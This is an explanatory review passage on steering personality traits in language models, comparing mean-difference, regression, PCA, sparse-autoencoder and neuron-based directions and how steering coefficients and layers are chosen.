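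Frising and Balcells then used these explanations as character descriptions. They gave the model a description, instructed it to respond consistently with it, and asked it ten general questions. Some questions, such as one about a difficult decision, left room for personality, but others, such as "What are the primary colors?", left little. They recorded activations at every layer in three ways: at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the prompt, and averaged over the response.

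For each trait and layer, they averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, then fitted a linear regression:

s = w · a + b

Here s is the trait score, a is the averaged activation and b is a constant. The dot means multiplying each coordinate of w by the matching coordinate of a and adding up the products. Fitting the equation means finding the w and b that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. The resulting w is the trait direction.

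Averaging smooths out the peculiarities of individual characters, and Frising and Balcells found that it gave more stable directions. But it leaves at most 41 data points, one for each score from 10 to 50. This model has 8,192 coordinates, each with its own weight, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data equally well, and which one is chosen depends on the fitting procedure.

The directions nevertheless detected personality well in a separate test, in which the model received adjectives known to belong to one end or the other of each trait. The directions cleanly separated the two kinds of adjective, most accurately in the middle to late layers. The adjectives were not used in the fit, so this is good evidence that the directions generalise beyond the questionnaire. However, the prompts in both the fit and the test explicitly described a personality. The directions may therefore detect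 which personality the model has been told to adopt, and might do less well when the prompt does not describe one.

Frising and Balcells also found that the directions for different traits were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), while those for the same trait were reasonably similar across the three ways of recording activations. The similarity is more informative, because two random directions in a space of 8,192 dimensions would also be nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity typically about 0.01 in magnitude.

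Regression can also make related traits look separate. Suppose extraversion and openness each have their own coordinate, and their scores correlate at 0.5 across characters. A regression on extraversion needs only the first coordinate and gives (1, 0), while a regression on openness gives the orthogonal direction (0, 1). But characters high in extraversion also tend to be higher in openness, so the mean differences point along (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Both pairs of directions describe the data correctly, but only the mean differences include the overlap between the traits.

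### Directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, without using labels for which texts are high or low in a trait. If the texts differ mainly in that trait, the first principal component should match it. Frising and Balcells tested this using singular value decomposition, the standard calculation behind PCA. The direction of greatest variance was almost orthogonal to the regression directions at the last token. It also changed almost completely depending on which tokens they used and tended to be the same for every trait. They concluded that it carried no information about the traits.

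In the three-dimensional example, if the topic value in the first pair were 10 instead of 1, the mean difference would still be (2, 1, 0), because topic would still cancel. But the four points would vary mainly by topic, so the first principal component would be about 87 degrees from the mean difference.

Applying PCA to the differences within pairs removes the topic, but PCA finds directions of variation, and the differences in a perfect set of pairs don't vary. In the example, both differences are (2, 1, 0), so there is no principal component, as Im and Li point out for this idealised case. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, because a vector and its opposite describe the same spread. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, therefore checks which end the high texts fall on and reverses the vector if necessary.

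Im and Li compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7B Llama chat model, and the mean difference gave the target answer the highest average probability for all seven. For corrigibility, meaning acceptance of correction by humans, that probability was 85.7% with the mean difference, 64.3% with PCA on the differences, and 79.5% with the weights of a classifier trained to tell the two sides apart. None of the seven behaviours was a personality trait, but PCA failed for reasons unrelated to the subject of the texts.

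Allbert and colleagues had more success with PCA because they applied it to different data. They first computed a difference of means for each of 179 trait words, using a set of 1,500 prompts, and then looked for principal components among the 179 vectors. Averaging over so many prompts should have removed most of the variation due to topic, leaving mainly the differences between traits.

The components make sense as descriptions of personality. One end of the first is close to "neglectful" and "uninterested", and the other is close to "strategic thinker" and "planner". The second runs from "outgoing" and "extroverted" to "loner" and "unsympathetic", which mixes extraversion with agreeableness. When Allbert and colleagues sorted the vectors into 20 clusters, most of the clusters were sensible, though "homebody" was grouped with "outgoing" and "sociable". They also built an interface that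 lets users design a personality by adjusting the components, but they show only screenshots and report no measurements of how well it works.

Allbert and colleagues compute a separate direction for each trait. They do not claim that personality has a single global direction, although Frising and Balcells describe this earlier work as making that claim. The two sets of results are compatible because the largest differences among raw activations may be unrelated to personality, while the largest differences among trait vectors almost have to be related to it.

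### Predicting a trait and causing it

A regression or a classifier finds the weights that best predict the trait, and these can differ from the direction in which the trait moves the activations. For the four texts in the table, the shortest set of regression weights that separates high from low perfectly is proportional to (5, 4, −1). These weights give both high texts a score of 22 and both low texts a score of 8. The mean difference gives less uniform scores, 8 and 7 for the high texts and 3 and 2 for the low ones.

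But the regression gives topic a weight of −1, although the high and low texts have exactly the same topics. This weight comes from differences within each side, where the text from pair 1 has one more unit of trait, one less of length and one more of topic than the text from pair 2. Subtracting some topic cancels this irrelevant variation and makes the scores more consistent. That is useful for prediction, but steering with (5, 4, −1) would push the text away from a topic for no reason connected with extraversion, and would add proportionally more length than steering with the mean difference.

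Neuroscientists have the same problem when they decode brain activity. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* explains that a decoder often gives weight to sources with no relevant signal to cancel noise they share with other sources. The usual remedy, the Haufe transformation, multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the data, a table of how much each pair of coordinates varies together. In the example, this turns (5, 4, −1) into (7, 3.5, 0), which has the same direction as the mean difference but a different length.

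Sadeghi and Becker tested how much this matters in three language models. They constructed a continuous range of directions between a classifier and the mean difference:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is now the covariance matrix of texts within the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, the correction for covariance disappears and the direction w points along the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w becomes more like a classifier. To make the comparison fair, the strength of each direction was adjusted so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally.

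The best detectors lay towards the classifier end of the range. They scored a text with the concept above one without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. The best directions for steering were always closer to the mean difference. For truthfulness, the best detector had 21–64% of the mean difference's effect on the model's answers. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction steered better than both. That advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts used for detecting and steering matched.

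Classifier weights and the mean difference point in nearly the same direction when the two sides are easy to tell apart. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.98 to 0.99 between them for compassion in two models. For honesty in one of those models, where the two sides overlapped more, the similarity was 0.80.

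Nobody seems to have run Sadeghi and Becker's comparison on Big Five traits. If their result also holds for these traits, Frising and Balcells's regression directions would be better for detecting personality than for changing it, which could partly explain why those directions had so little effect on open-ended writing.

Even a mean difference only shows what accompanies a trait, and only steering with it can show whether it affects the output.

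### Different vectors with the same effect

If steering with a vector does make the text more extraverted, it is tempting to conclude that the vector is the model's representation of extraversion. Venkatesh and Kurapath, in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this does not follow, because infinitely many other vectors would have had the same effect. For a small push, they approximate the model's output as

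o ≈ o₀ + αJv

where o₀ is the list of scores for each possible next token without steering, α is the steering coefficient, and J is a matrix that gives the change in each score for a small change in each coordinate. Suppose there is some vector u for which Ju = 0, meaning that the later layers ignore it. Then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u produce the same output. In the three-dimensional example, if later layers ignored the topic coordinate, (2, 1, 0) and (2, 1, 50) would steer identically.

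The proof makes three mild assumptions explicit: the model is smooth enough for the linear approximation, the prompts are varied enough for different personas to produce different activations, and steering has some effect. The proof also needs there to be directions that J maps to zero, which is less certain. A model has many more possible tokens than coordinates, so the dimensions of J don't guarantee that such directions exist. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on evidence that many directions have very little effect, which gives approximate equivalence. The proof also treats the directions with no effect as the same for every prompt, although J changes from prompt to prompt.

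Their experiments support the claim less strongly than the theory does. They computed vectors for five traits, including agreeableness, in a Llama and a Qwen model, then added random vectors orthogonal to each one. Classifiers scored the resulting texts almost the same with and without the random vectors. The average difference was 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen, below the 0.2 that researchers conventionally treat as negligible. In a later test with prompts like those used to compute the vectors, however, the difference reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits, but the measure divides by the spread of the scores, so extra noise should normally make the difference smaller.

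The next-token scores also moved. For agreeableness in Qwen, steering shifted them by a distance of 75.7, and adding an orthogonal vector of the same size shifted them by another 64.6, so it clearly affected the later layers. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that this second shift is smaller than the distance between the effects of v and of a random vector, with a ratio of 0.67 to 0.73 across the Qwen traits. A model that responded equally to every direction would give a ratio of about 0.71, because the tips of two equally long arrows at right angles are 1.41 times as far apart as either arrow is long. The ratios for Llama are lower, at 0.47 to 0.68, which leaves more room for the possibility that some directions affect the scores less than others.

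Better evidence comes from vectors that researchers computed in different ways for the same purpose. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven prompt formats on 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of assistants. The formats produced vectors that pointed in clearly different directions but worked about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

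Someone who only wants a chatbot to sound more outgoing can use any of the equivalent vectors. The choice matters more for claims about how traits relate to each other inside a model, because researchers often base these claims on the angles between vectors. Suppose two traits have the vectors (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0), which are orthogonal. If later layers ignore the third coordinate, (2, 0, 10) and (0, 2, 10) have exactly the same effects on the output as the original pair, but their cosine similarity is 0.96.

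## Finding trait features with sparse autoencoders

The 4,096 numbers in a mean difference don't show how much of it comes from the trait and how much from sentence length or politeness. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks an activation down into a few components from a fixed set of many thousands. If extraversion, length and politeness each had a separate component, a researcher could steer with extraversion and leave out the other two.

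### How the autoencoder works

Neurons are the units inside each layer of a model, and their values rise and fall with the text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding", since many neurons are active on several unrelated kinds of text. The usual explanation is superposition. A model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and these patterns overlap. A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate the patterns by giving each concept its own number.

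The encoder turns an activation x into a code f, and the decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the activation, x̂:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the weights W and the constants b. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The code is much longer than the activation. In one autoencoder for a Llama-based model, the code has 32,768 numbers and the activation has 4,096. Each number in the code is the value of one feature, and each feature's direction in the residual stream is its column in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's value and adds up the results.

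With eight times as many features as coordinates, rebuilding the activation is easy. The difficulty is to do it with few features at a time, so training minimises two things at once:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of all the feature values, multiplied by λ. Suppose an activation is (3, 4) and every feature's direction has length 1. Two features along the axes can reconstruct it with values of 3 and 4, which makes the second term 7λ. A single feature along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with a value of 5, which makes the second term only 5λ. If (3, 4) turns up often enough, training will tend to produce a feature for it.

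Features therefore reflect combinations that are common in the autoencoder's training text, and nothing in the training refers to personality. If warm wording and exclamation marks nearly always occur together in that text, representing both with one feature is sparser than using two. The autoencoder then won't separate them, however carefully someone writes the contrastive pairs.

*LangFIR* (2026) describes two common alternatives to the second term. A Top-K autoencoder keeps the K largest values in each code and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. In all these designs a feature's active values are positive, so a feature for extraversion can be high on extraverted text but is zero on both introverted text and unrelated text, such as a recipe.

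### Searching a million features

Zhang and colleagues steered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for which other researchers had already trained a sparse autoencoder at every layer. This gave them roughly a million features to search. For each trait, they ran the 500 high and 500 low sentences through the model and encoded the activation at every token. For each sentence, they kept only the highest value that each feature reached at any token. If a feature's values over five tokens are 0, 0, 3.1, 0 and 0.4, the sentence gets 3.1 for that feature.

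This step, max pooling, suits personality because a trait may show in a single word. Its weakness is that longer sentences give a feature more chances to be active. A feature that is active on a random 2% of tokens will be active somewhere in 33% of 20-token sentences but 55% of 40-token sentences. That difference would be large enough to pass the next test, so the search depends on the two sides having similar lengths, as they do in Zhang and colleagues' pairs.

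A feature fires on a sentence if its pooled value is above zero. Zhang and colleagues kept a feature as a candidate if it passed the two thresholds from the paraphrase test: a gap of more than 80 sentences between the sides and a firing rate above 20% on at least one side. They ignored the sign of the difference, so features for the low pole could qualify too. The 20% threshold excludes few additional features, because any feature with a gap of more than 80 sentences already fires on more than 16% of one side.

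The threshold is high enough to keep candidates from passing by luck. A feature that fires on half of all sentences, whatever the trait, would reach a gap of 80 by chance less than once in two million tries. A lower threshold could let false candidates through, because chance matches become more likely as the number of comparisons grows. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for their number.

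More worryingly, Meloux and colleagues point out that sparse autoencoders can give plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. A random network still passes information about each word along its residual stream, so an autoencoder could well find a feature there that fires on the word "enthusiasm" and easily passes both thresholds, although the network has learned nothing about personality. A candidate feature's firing therefore shows only that the sentences differ in some way that the activations preserve, not that the model uses the feature to write in character.

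Zhang and colleagues therefore steered with every candidate. They used six open questions per trait, one for each facet, such as how the model would behave when minor details are important. The vector they added was

v = α φ w

where w is the feature's direction, φ is the highest value the feature reached during training, and α is the steering coefficient, which they varied from −5 to +5. A coefficient of +5 pushes five times as hard as the feature's strongest recorded activation. Qwen3-235B, which had also written the contrastive sentences, then judged the replies. It accepted a feature if the replies were coherent and moved clearly between the poles of the trait as α changed, in either direction.

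A good result at +5 doesn't guarantee a milder version of the same effect at +2, which is a good reason to try several coefficients rather than only the two extremes. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a model towards four different tasks at four different strengths. Hewitt was looking for such a vector, so it is probably not typical.

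### Features that fire but don't steer

Most candidates turned out to be poor at steering. Zhang and colleagues print three examples, and the gap in firing is a bad guide to which of them works:

| Trait | Layer | Fires on high sentences | Fires on low sentences | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 23 | 88.4% | 9.6% | Almost none |
| Extraversion | 14 | 93.4% | 25.8% | Clear |
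| Openness | 9 | 97.6% | 18.2% | Slight |

The extraversion feature has the smallest gap and the clearest effect. The conscientiousness feature's average value was nearly 14 times as high on conscientious sentences as on unconscientious ones, but the model gave much the same reply at every coefficient from −5 to +5, saying it would stay "calm and focused" and analyse the situation. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this feature is largely irrelevant to the output.

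The final five features, one per trait, show the same mismatch. In the paraphrased sentences, the conscientiousness feature has more than twice the firing gap of the neuroticism feature. But steering with it at ±5 made the model's questionnaire score for conscientiousness range only from 0.83 to 0.90, while steering with the neuroticism feature made the neuroticism score range from 0.10 to 0.44.

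A feature that fires on text showing a trait may not steer the model toward that trait. The encoder determines when the feature fires, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction, which may have little effect on the later layers.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, gave features in Google's Gemma 2 models two separate scores. The input score measures how well a feature matches the tokens on which it is active, and the output score measures its effect on the text the model writes. One feature with an input score of 0.82 was strongly active on the word "primary". Steering hard with it made the model repeat "school", which tends to follow "primary". Features with high output scores gave fluent, relevant text even when their input scores were low. Choosing features by output score made steering two to three times as effective, which brought it much closer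 to fine-tuning methods.

Depth may also have made the conscientiousness feature less effective, since few layers come after layer 23 to act on it. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) searched for the coefficient at which each feature has a given effect. In a model with nine billion weights, 2.7% of features at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 hadn't reached that effect at the highest coefficient tested. The five features that Zhang and colleagues chose all lie between layers 6 and 13.

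The layer-23 conscientiousness feature might have looked more relevant with a larger steering coefficient. In a smaller study of individualism and collectivism, Zhang and colleagues used coefficients of ±20, and a feature at layer 22 switched the model from advocating interdependence to advocating self-reliance. The question they asked about conscientiousness also left little room for the model to become more conscientious, because it already described itself as calm and careful without steering. That doesn't explain why it failed to become less conscientious at −5.

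Generating and judging text for every candidate is slow. *Look Before You Steer* begins in nearly the same way as Zhang and colleagues, with max pooling and a difference in firing frequency, but compares task prompts with neutral ones and keeps the top 300 features. It then holds each feature at a fixed value, adds up how much the probability of every possible next token changes, and discards the feature if the total is below 0.01 out of a maximum of 2. This quickly removes features that do nothing, but not those that do the wrong thing, such as the one that produced "school", so the remaining candidates for a trait would still need the slower test.

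Ranking features by a firing statistic can also leave out useful ones. Autoencoders often split one concept into several similar features, each of which fires on only part of the relevant text and so gets a lower score. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the top-scoring features did not give the best steering. Features whose directions were close to that of a trained classifier tended to steer about equally well, regardless of their scores.

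### The judge against the psychologists

To find out how far they could rely on Qwen3-235B, Zhang and colleagues had three psychologists assess the same 723 candidates. The psychologists worked independently at first and then discussed their disagreements until they reached a consensus. The judge kept 286 features, the psychologists kept 138, and the two lists had 103 in common. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

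| | Psychologists accepted | Psychologists rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 103 | 183 | 286 |
| Judge rejected | 35 | 402 | 437 |
| Total | 138 | 585 | 723 |

The judge found 103 of the 138 valid features, a recall of 74.6%. Of the 286 features it chose, 103 were valid, a precision of 36.0%. Zhang and colleagues report the recall and take it as a sign that language models are effective assistants, but add that precision still requires human oversight. If a researcher relied on the judge alone and picked one of its features at random, there would be a nearly two in three chance that the psychologists had rejected it.

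Of the 286 features the judge picked, 103 were valid, compared with about 55 if it had picked at random. But its chance-corrected agreement with the psychologists (kappa) was only 0.31, while the psychologists' average agreement with each other before their discussion was 0.74.

Although its instructions were to reject a feature if in doubt, the judge accepted twice as many as the psychologists did. This may be partly because the judge saw the coefficient next to each reply and a shift in either direction counted, so a chance drift in tone across a handful of replies could easily look like a trend. A fairer test would hide the coefficients, shuffle the replies, and ask the judge to order them from low to high.

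The psychologists rejected 585 of the 723 candidates (81%), which also indicates the size of the gap between firing and steering. Their initial agreement was lowest for conscientiousness, with a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.87 for agreeableness.

In the final procedure, a psychologist checks the judge's labels and passes uncertain cases to a panel of three. This should catch most of the false acceptances. It would recover features like the 35 that the judge missed only if the psychologist reads the rejections as carefully as the acceptances, although losing a few features is acceptable for someone who needs just one that works per trait.

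### Full stops and spreadsheets

Zhang and colleagues' token lists, which cover up to three tokens per high sentence, suggest what the five chosen features respond to. For extraversion, "energy" and "lively" are near the top. The neuroticism list has "feel" in 30% of the sentences, with "overwhelmed" and "unable" further down. The conscientiousness feature was active on the full stop in 346 of 347 sentences, and in most of them it was active on no other token.

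Zhang and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents the trait as a property of the whole sentence. A full stop's activation can draw on every earlier token, so it is a natural place for a model to summarise the sentence.

But the feature may represent good behaviour in general rather than conscientiousness, and the effects of steering fit this reading rather well. Zhang and colleagues ran the steered model on SocialEval, a benchmark of social skills, and list eleven skills for this feature, all of which rose between −5 and +5. Responsibility management rose from 0.45 to 0.62, as one would expect, but so did trust (0.49 to 0.62), optimism (0.54 to 0.67) and teamwork (0.43 to 0.63). Optimism isn't part of conscientiousness in the Big Five, but it would fit a feature for being generally admirable.

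Counting how often the conscientiousness feature fires on the full stops of the agreeableness and emotional stability sentences could help decide between the two readings. Those sentences also describe good behaviour, but most don't involve planning or duty. If the feature fires there too, it is probably a feature for good behaviour.

The openness feature has a different problem. Its most frequent tokens include "unconventional", "norms", "conventional" and "traditional". Sentences about defying tradition and about respecting it both mention tradition, so the feature may partly track the topic rather than the attitude toward it. That would explain why it had the smallest firing gap of the five features and hardly moved the questionnaire score.

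### Vectors built from many features

A trait as broad as openness may not have a feature of its own. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs*, used the same model as Zhang and colleagues but combined up to dozens of features at a single layer. They averaged the activations for each side of the contrast, encoded the two averages with the sparse autoencoder, and then ranked the features by how much their values differed between the two.

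The order of encoding and averaging matters because of the ReLU. Suppose a feature's value before the ReLU is 4 on one text and −6 on another. Encoding each text separately gives 4 and 0, which average to 2. Averaging first gives −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Courtis and Hu's ranking can therefore miss features that are strong on a few texts and absent from the rest, whereas Zhang and colleagues count those texts one by one.

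Courtis and Hu added the directions of the features that were stronger on the high side and subtracted those that were stronger on the low side, each in proportion to its difference. They had to choose four numbers: how many features to add, how many to subtract, and how strongly to do each. They started with five values for each number, or 625 combinations, and refined the best one. To score a combination, they measured how similar the model's text was to reference texts for the trait, then subtracted half the relative loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

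The best combination for extraversion added 9 features and subtracted 4. The best one for conscientiousness added 18 and subtracted 21, and the best one for openness added 25. Courtis and Hu suggest that the model stores extraversion more compactly than openness. That may be right, but 25 was the top of the range they searched, so a wider search might have given a higher number for openness.

Adding all the features at equal strength would roughly reproduce the mean difference, because the decoder would be reconstructing it. With 13 or 39 features, the vector lies somewhere between a single feature and the mean difference. Because the features are ranked automatically, the vector excludes a confound only if that confound's features are too weak to be selected. Courtis and Hu also concede that their similarity measure can count talk about a trait as the trait itself. For example, when they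 turned conscientiousness up, the model's journal entry described "staring at these spreadsheets and spreadsheets, like it's some kind of therapy".

Tang and colleagues also combine features, but they find the weights by training. Despite the phrase "contrastive SAE" in the paper's title, the autoencoder itself is a standard one, and the contrastive training applies only to the steering vector. They select the features that best separate the high and low sentences for a facet, and start from the difference between the average codes on the two sides:

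v = (μ⁺ − μ⁻) ⊙ m

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average codes, and m is a list of ones and zeros that removes every feature outside the selection. In each training step, they add v to the code of a low sentence and compute the cosine similarity of the result with the high average, c⁺, and with the low average, c⁻. The contrastive loss is

−log [ exp(s c⁺) / (exp(s c⁺) + exp(s c⁻)) ]

where s is a scaling constant. The loss shrinks as the altered code moves towards the high average and away from the low one. With s = 10, similarities of 0.8 and 0.5 give a loss of only 0.05, so training would soon have little left to improve. Tang and colleagues therefore lower c⁺ and raise c⁻ slightly before computing the loss. If that turns 0.8 and 0.5 into 0.7 and 0.6, the loss is 0.31, and the vector keeps improving. Two further terms pull the altered code closer to the high average in distance and keep v small.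 The decoder then turns the finished v into a vector for the residual stream.

Removing the contrastive loss and training on distance alone made the altered codes less similar to both averages, and the model's accuracy at playing characters fell below that of the untrained starting vector. One possible reason is that the distance term, which is the distance to the high average minus the distance to the low average, doesn't penalise overshooting. For example, with a high average of (3, 1) and a low average of (1, 3), the term is −2.83 at both (3, 1) and (7, −3), even though the similarity to the high average is 1 at the first point and 0.75 at the second.

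Accuracy rose well above its starting point with the contrastive loss. Training never generates text, so it doesn't guard against features that activate without steering the model's behaviour, and the gain in accuracy is the main evidence that the method works anyway. The choice of autoencoder also seems a little odd, because Tang and colleagues trained theirs on Wikipedia text, where people rarely describe their own social behaviour. Courtis and Hu used one trained on a million chatbot conversations.

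### Searching neurons instead

Inducing a trait may not require an autoencoder. In *Neuron-based Personality Trait Induction in Large Language Models*, Deng, Tang and colleagues (2024) found the model's own neurons related to each Big Five trait by comparing neurons on opposite aspects of that trait. Changing the values of these neurons induced the trait about as effectively as fine-tuning.

In the autumn of 2026 several researchers argued that most neurons do not mix unrelated concepts. If they did, one would expect steering with neurons to cause more side effects than steering with features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimated that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata counted each neuron's positive and negative values separately, and warns that the figures depend on how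 one defines a single job and how many weak activations one includes.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step raised another Qwen model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Short descriptions of neurons could be used to predict with 95% accuracy whether they would fire on a passage rather than on random text. They accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that neurons are as sparse a set of components as autoencoder features, whose sparsity was a large part of the case for using autoencoders.

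The evidence most relevant to steering comes from *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic. Each neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's current value. One neuron in a Llama model has the same effect on two seemingly unrelated questions. It makes the word "John" more likely both on a question about password-cracking software, for John the Ripper, and on a question about the Gospels, for John the evangelist. Judged by what they add, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. In a companion article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by both their inputs and their outputs, and found that the vectors these neurons add steer a model about as well as trained methods.

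Here again, the inputs that activate a feature may not show what it does when steered. Arad and colleagues found features that look meaningful from their inputs but steer badly, and Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that has a simple effect even though it looks meaningless from its inputs. A search for trait neurons that compares only their activity on sentences high and low in the trait could therefore select neurons that steer badly and miss ones that affect the trait.

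The case for neurons is not settled, because neurons that are each easy to describe can still be too numerous to follow. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the switching-off test on 23 models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

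For personality, the number of neurons matters more than the clarity of any one neuron. Adding "John" is a very narrow task, but a trait that shows up in word choice, punctuality and attitudes to deadlines is unlikely to depend on one neuron, so groups are more promising. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2026) built features from neurons that tend to be active together. In Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, steering with these features worked better than steering with either autoencoder features or the mean difference. That comparison used general concepts, and nobody seems to have run it on the Big Five.

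## Adding the direction during generation, and how the methods compare

While the model writes, a researcher adds a multiple of the trait direction to the residual stream:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer for the current token, v is the direction, and α is the steering coefficient. The formula is the same whether v comes from a mean difference, a regression or a sparse autoencoder, but results from different papers are harder to compare than the shared formula suggests. The papers differ in the length of v and in the layers and tokens where they add it, and any of these differences can determine whether a direction seems to work.

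### What a coefficient of 2 means

CAA multiplies the raw mean difference by the coefficient. Bhandari and colleagues first rescale their direction to length 1. Zhang and colleagues multiply a sparse feature's direction by the highest value the feature reached in training. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) uses half the mean difference, which is the distance from the centre of either the high or the low texts to the midpoint between the two centres.

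Suppose the mean difference at some layer has length 6, and a sparse feature for the same trait, with a direction of length 1, once reached a value of 10. A coefficient of 2 then gives these pushes:

| Method | What the coefficient multiplies | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | mean difference (6) | 12 |
| Blas and colleagues | half the mean difference (3) | 6 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | unit vector (1) | 2 |
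| Zhang and colleagues, sparse feature | direction times highest value (10) | 20 |

The strongest steering is ten times as strong as the weakest. Bhandari and colleagues used coefficients from 4 to 12, and Zhang and colleagues used CAA with a coefficient of 2, but we can't tell from these coefficients which group steered more strongly.

The coefficients of Frising and Balcells, which stay within 0.4 of zero, are even harder to interpret. A regression weight converts activation into questionnaire points. If a coordinate rises by 2 for every extra point on the trait, its weight is 0.5, and if it rises by only 0.5, its weight is 2. Without normalisation, a regression vector therefore tends to be longest for the traits that move the activations least, whereas a mean difference is longest for those that move them most. Frising and Balcells also add their vectors at every layer of an 80-layer model,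 so the effects accumulate.

Even one research group's coefficients can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported steering with sparse features at ±5. In July, *From Representations to Behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and Su, 2026) reported the same formula, sample replies and benchmark scores, but labelled the coefficients ±1. If the formula is right in both papers, ±1 means a push as large as the feature's strongest recorded activation, and ±5 means a push five times as large. The labels can't both be right for the same replies. The reported effects don't depend on the label, but anyone trying to reproduce them would have to find out which coefficient was used.

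Blas and colleagues measured the push in half-differences partly to make the best coefficient easier to find. Activations grow or shrink from layer to layer, so the best push might be a few unit vectors long at one layer and tens of thousands at another, and a search over a handful of fixed values can easily miss it. Half-differences adapt to each layer's scale, so the team could raise the coefficient in whole steps until the text became less fluent. Between no push and the best push, the target trait rose fairly steadily. In 96% of their 130 curves, a straight line accounted for at least 75% of the variation, and in just under half it accounted for at least 95%.

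Users still can't tell from a coefficient measured in half-differences how extraverted the text will be. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Dosing*, write that a steering coefficient has "no intrinsic behavioral meaning", and calibrate the strength against a judge model's scores instead. They train a small network that takes a description of a trait and gradually moves the activations, and a single number sets how far. Then they score the model's replies to ten questions at several settings, fit a rising curve to the scores, and use it to find the setting for whatever score the user requests.

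Requests for sycophancy scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100 in Qwen3 8B produced scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5 on ten new questions. After further training of the network, a score of 60 needed a setting of 1.22 for "evil" but 0.61 for hallucination, so the right setting for one trait is a poor guide to the right setting for another. The curve can't produce scores outside its range, which ruled out 6 to 14 of the 28 requests per model. None of the seven traits belonged to the Big Five. The calibration step doesn't depend on the network, and one could apply it to the coefficient of an ordinary mean difference.

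### Choosing tokens and layers

Steering works better when the vector is added at more tokens. Blas and colleagues compared adding their vector at every token of the reply with adding it at every second, third or fourth token. Adding it at every token had the strongest effect in all the models they analysed, followed by every second token. Frising and Balcells add their vector only at the final token of the input, before the reply begins. The model can still draw on that position when it computes later tokens, but the vector isn't added again, so its influence may well fade as the reply gets longer.

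Blas and colleagues found that steering open-ended answers generally worked best near the middle of the model. They saw no clear pattern across layers on multiple-choice questionnaires, so a researcher who picks a layer by its questionnaire scores could choose one that steers open-ended answers poorly.

Bhandari and colleagues argue that no single layer suits every trait and prompt. Their method, hybrid layer selection, combines two choices of layer, the first made in advance. For each trait, they add a very small push at each layer in turn, on neutral prompts, and compare the model's next-token probabilities with and without it. They score each layer by the distance between the two sets of probabilities, the KL divergence (which gives more weight to changes in high-probability tokens), and how often the most likely token changes. The layer with the highest score becomes the fixed choice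 for that trait.

For each new prompt, they also choose a second layer, the one where adding the direction most changes the scores of the possible next tokens. They then add the direction at both layers, with a weight of 0.8 at the fixed layer and 0.2 at the other.

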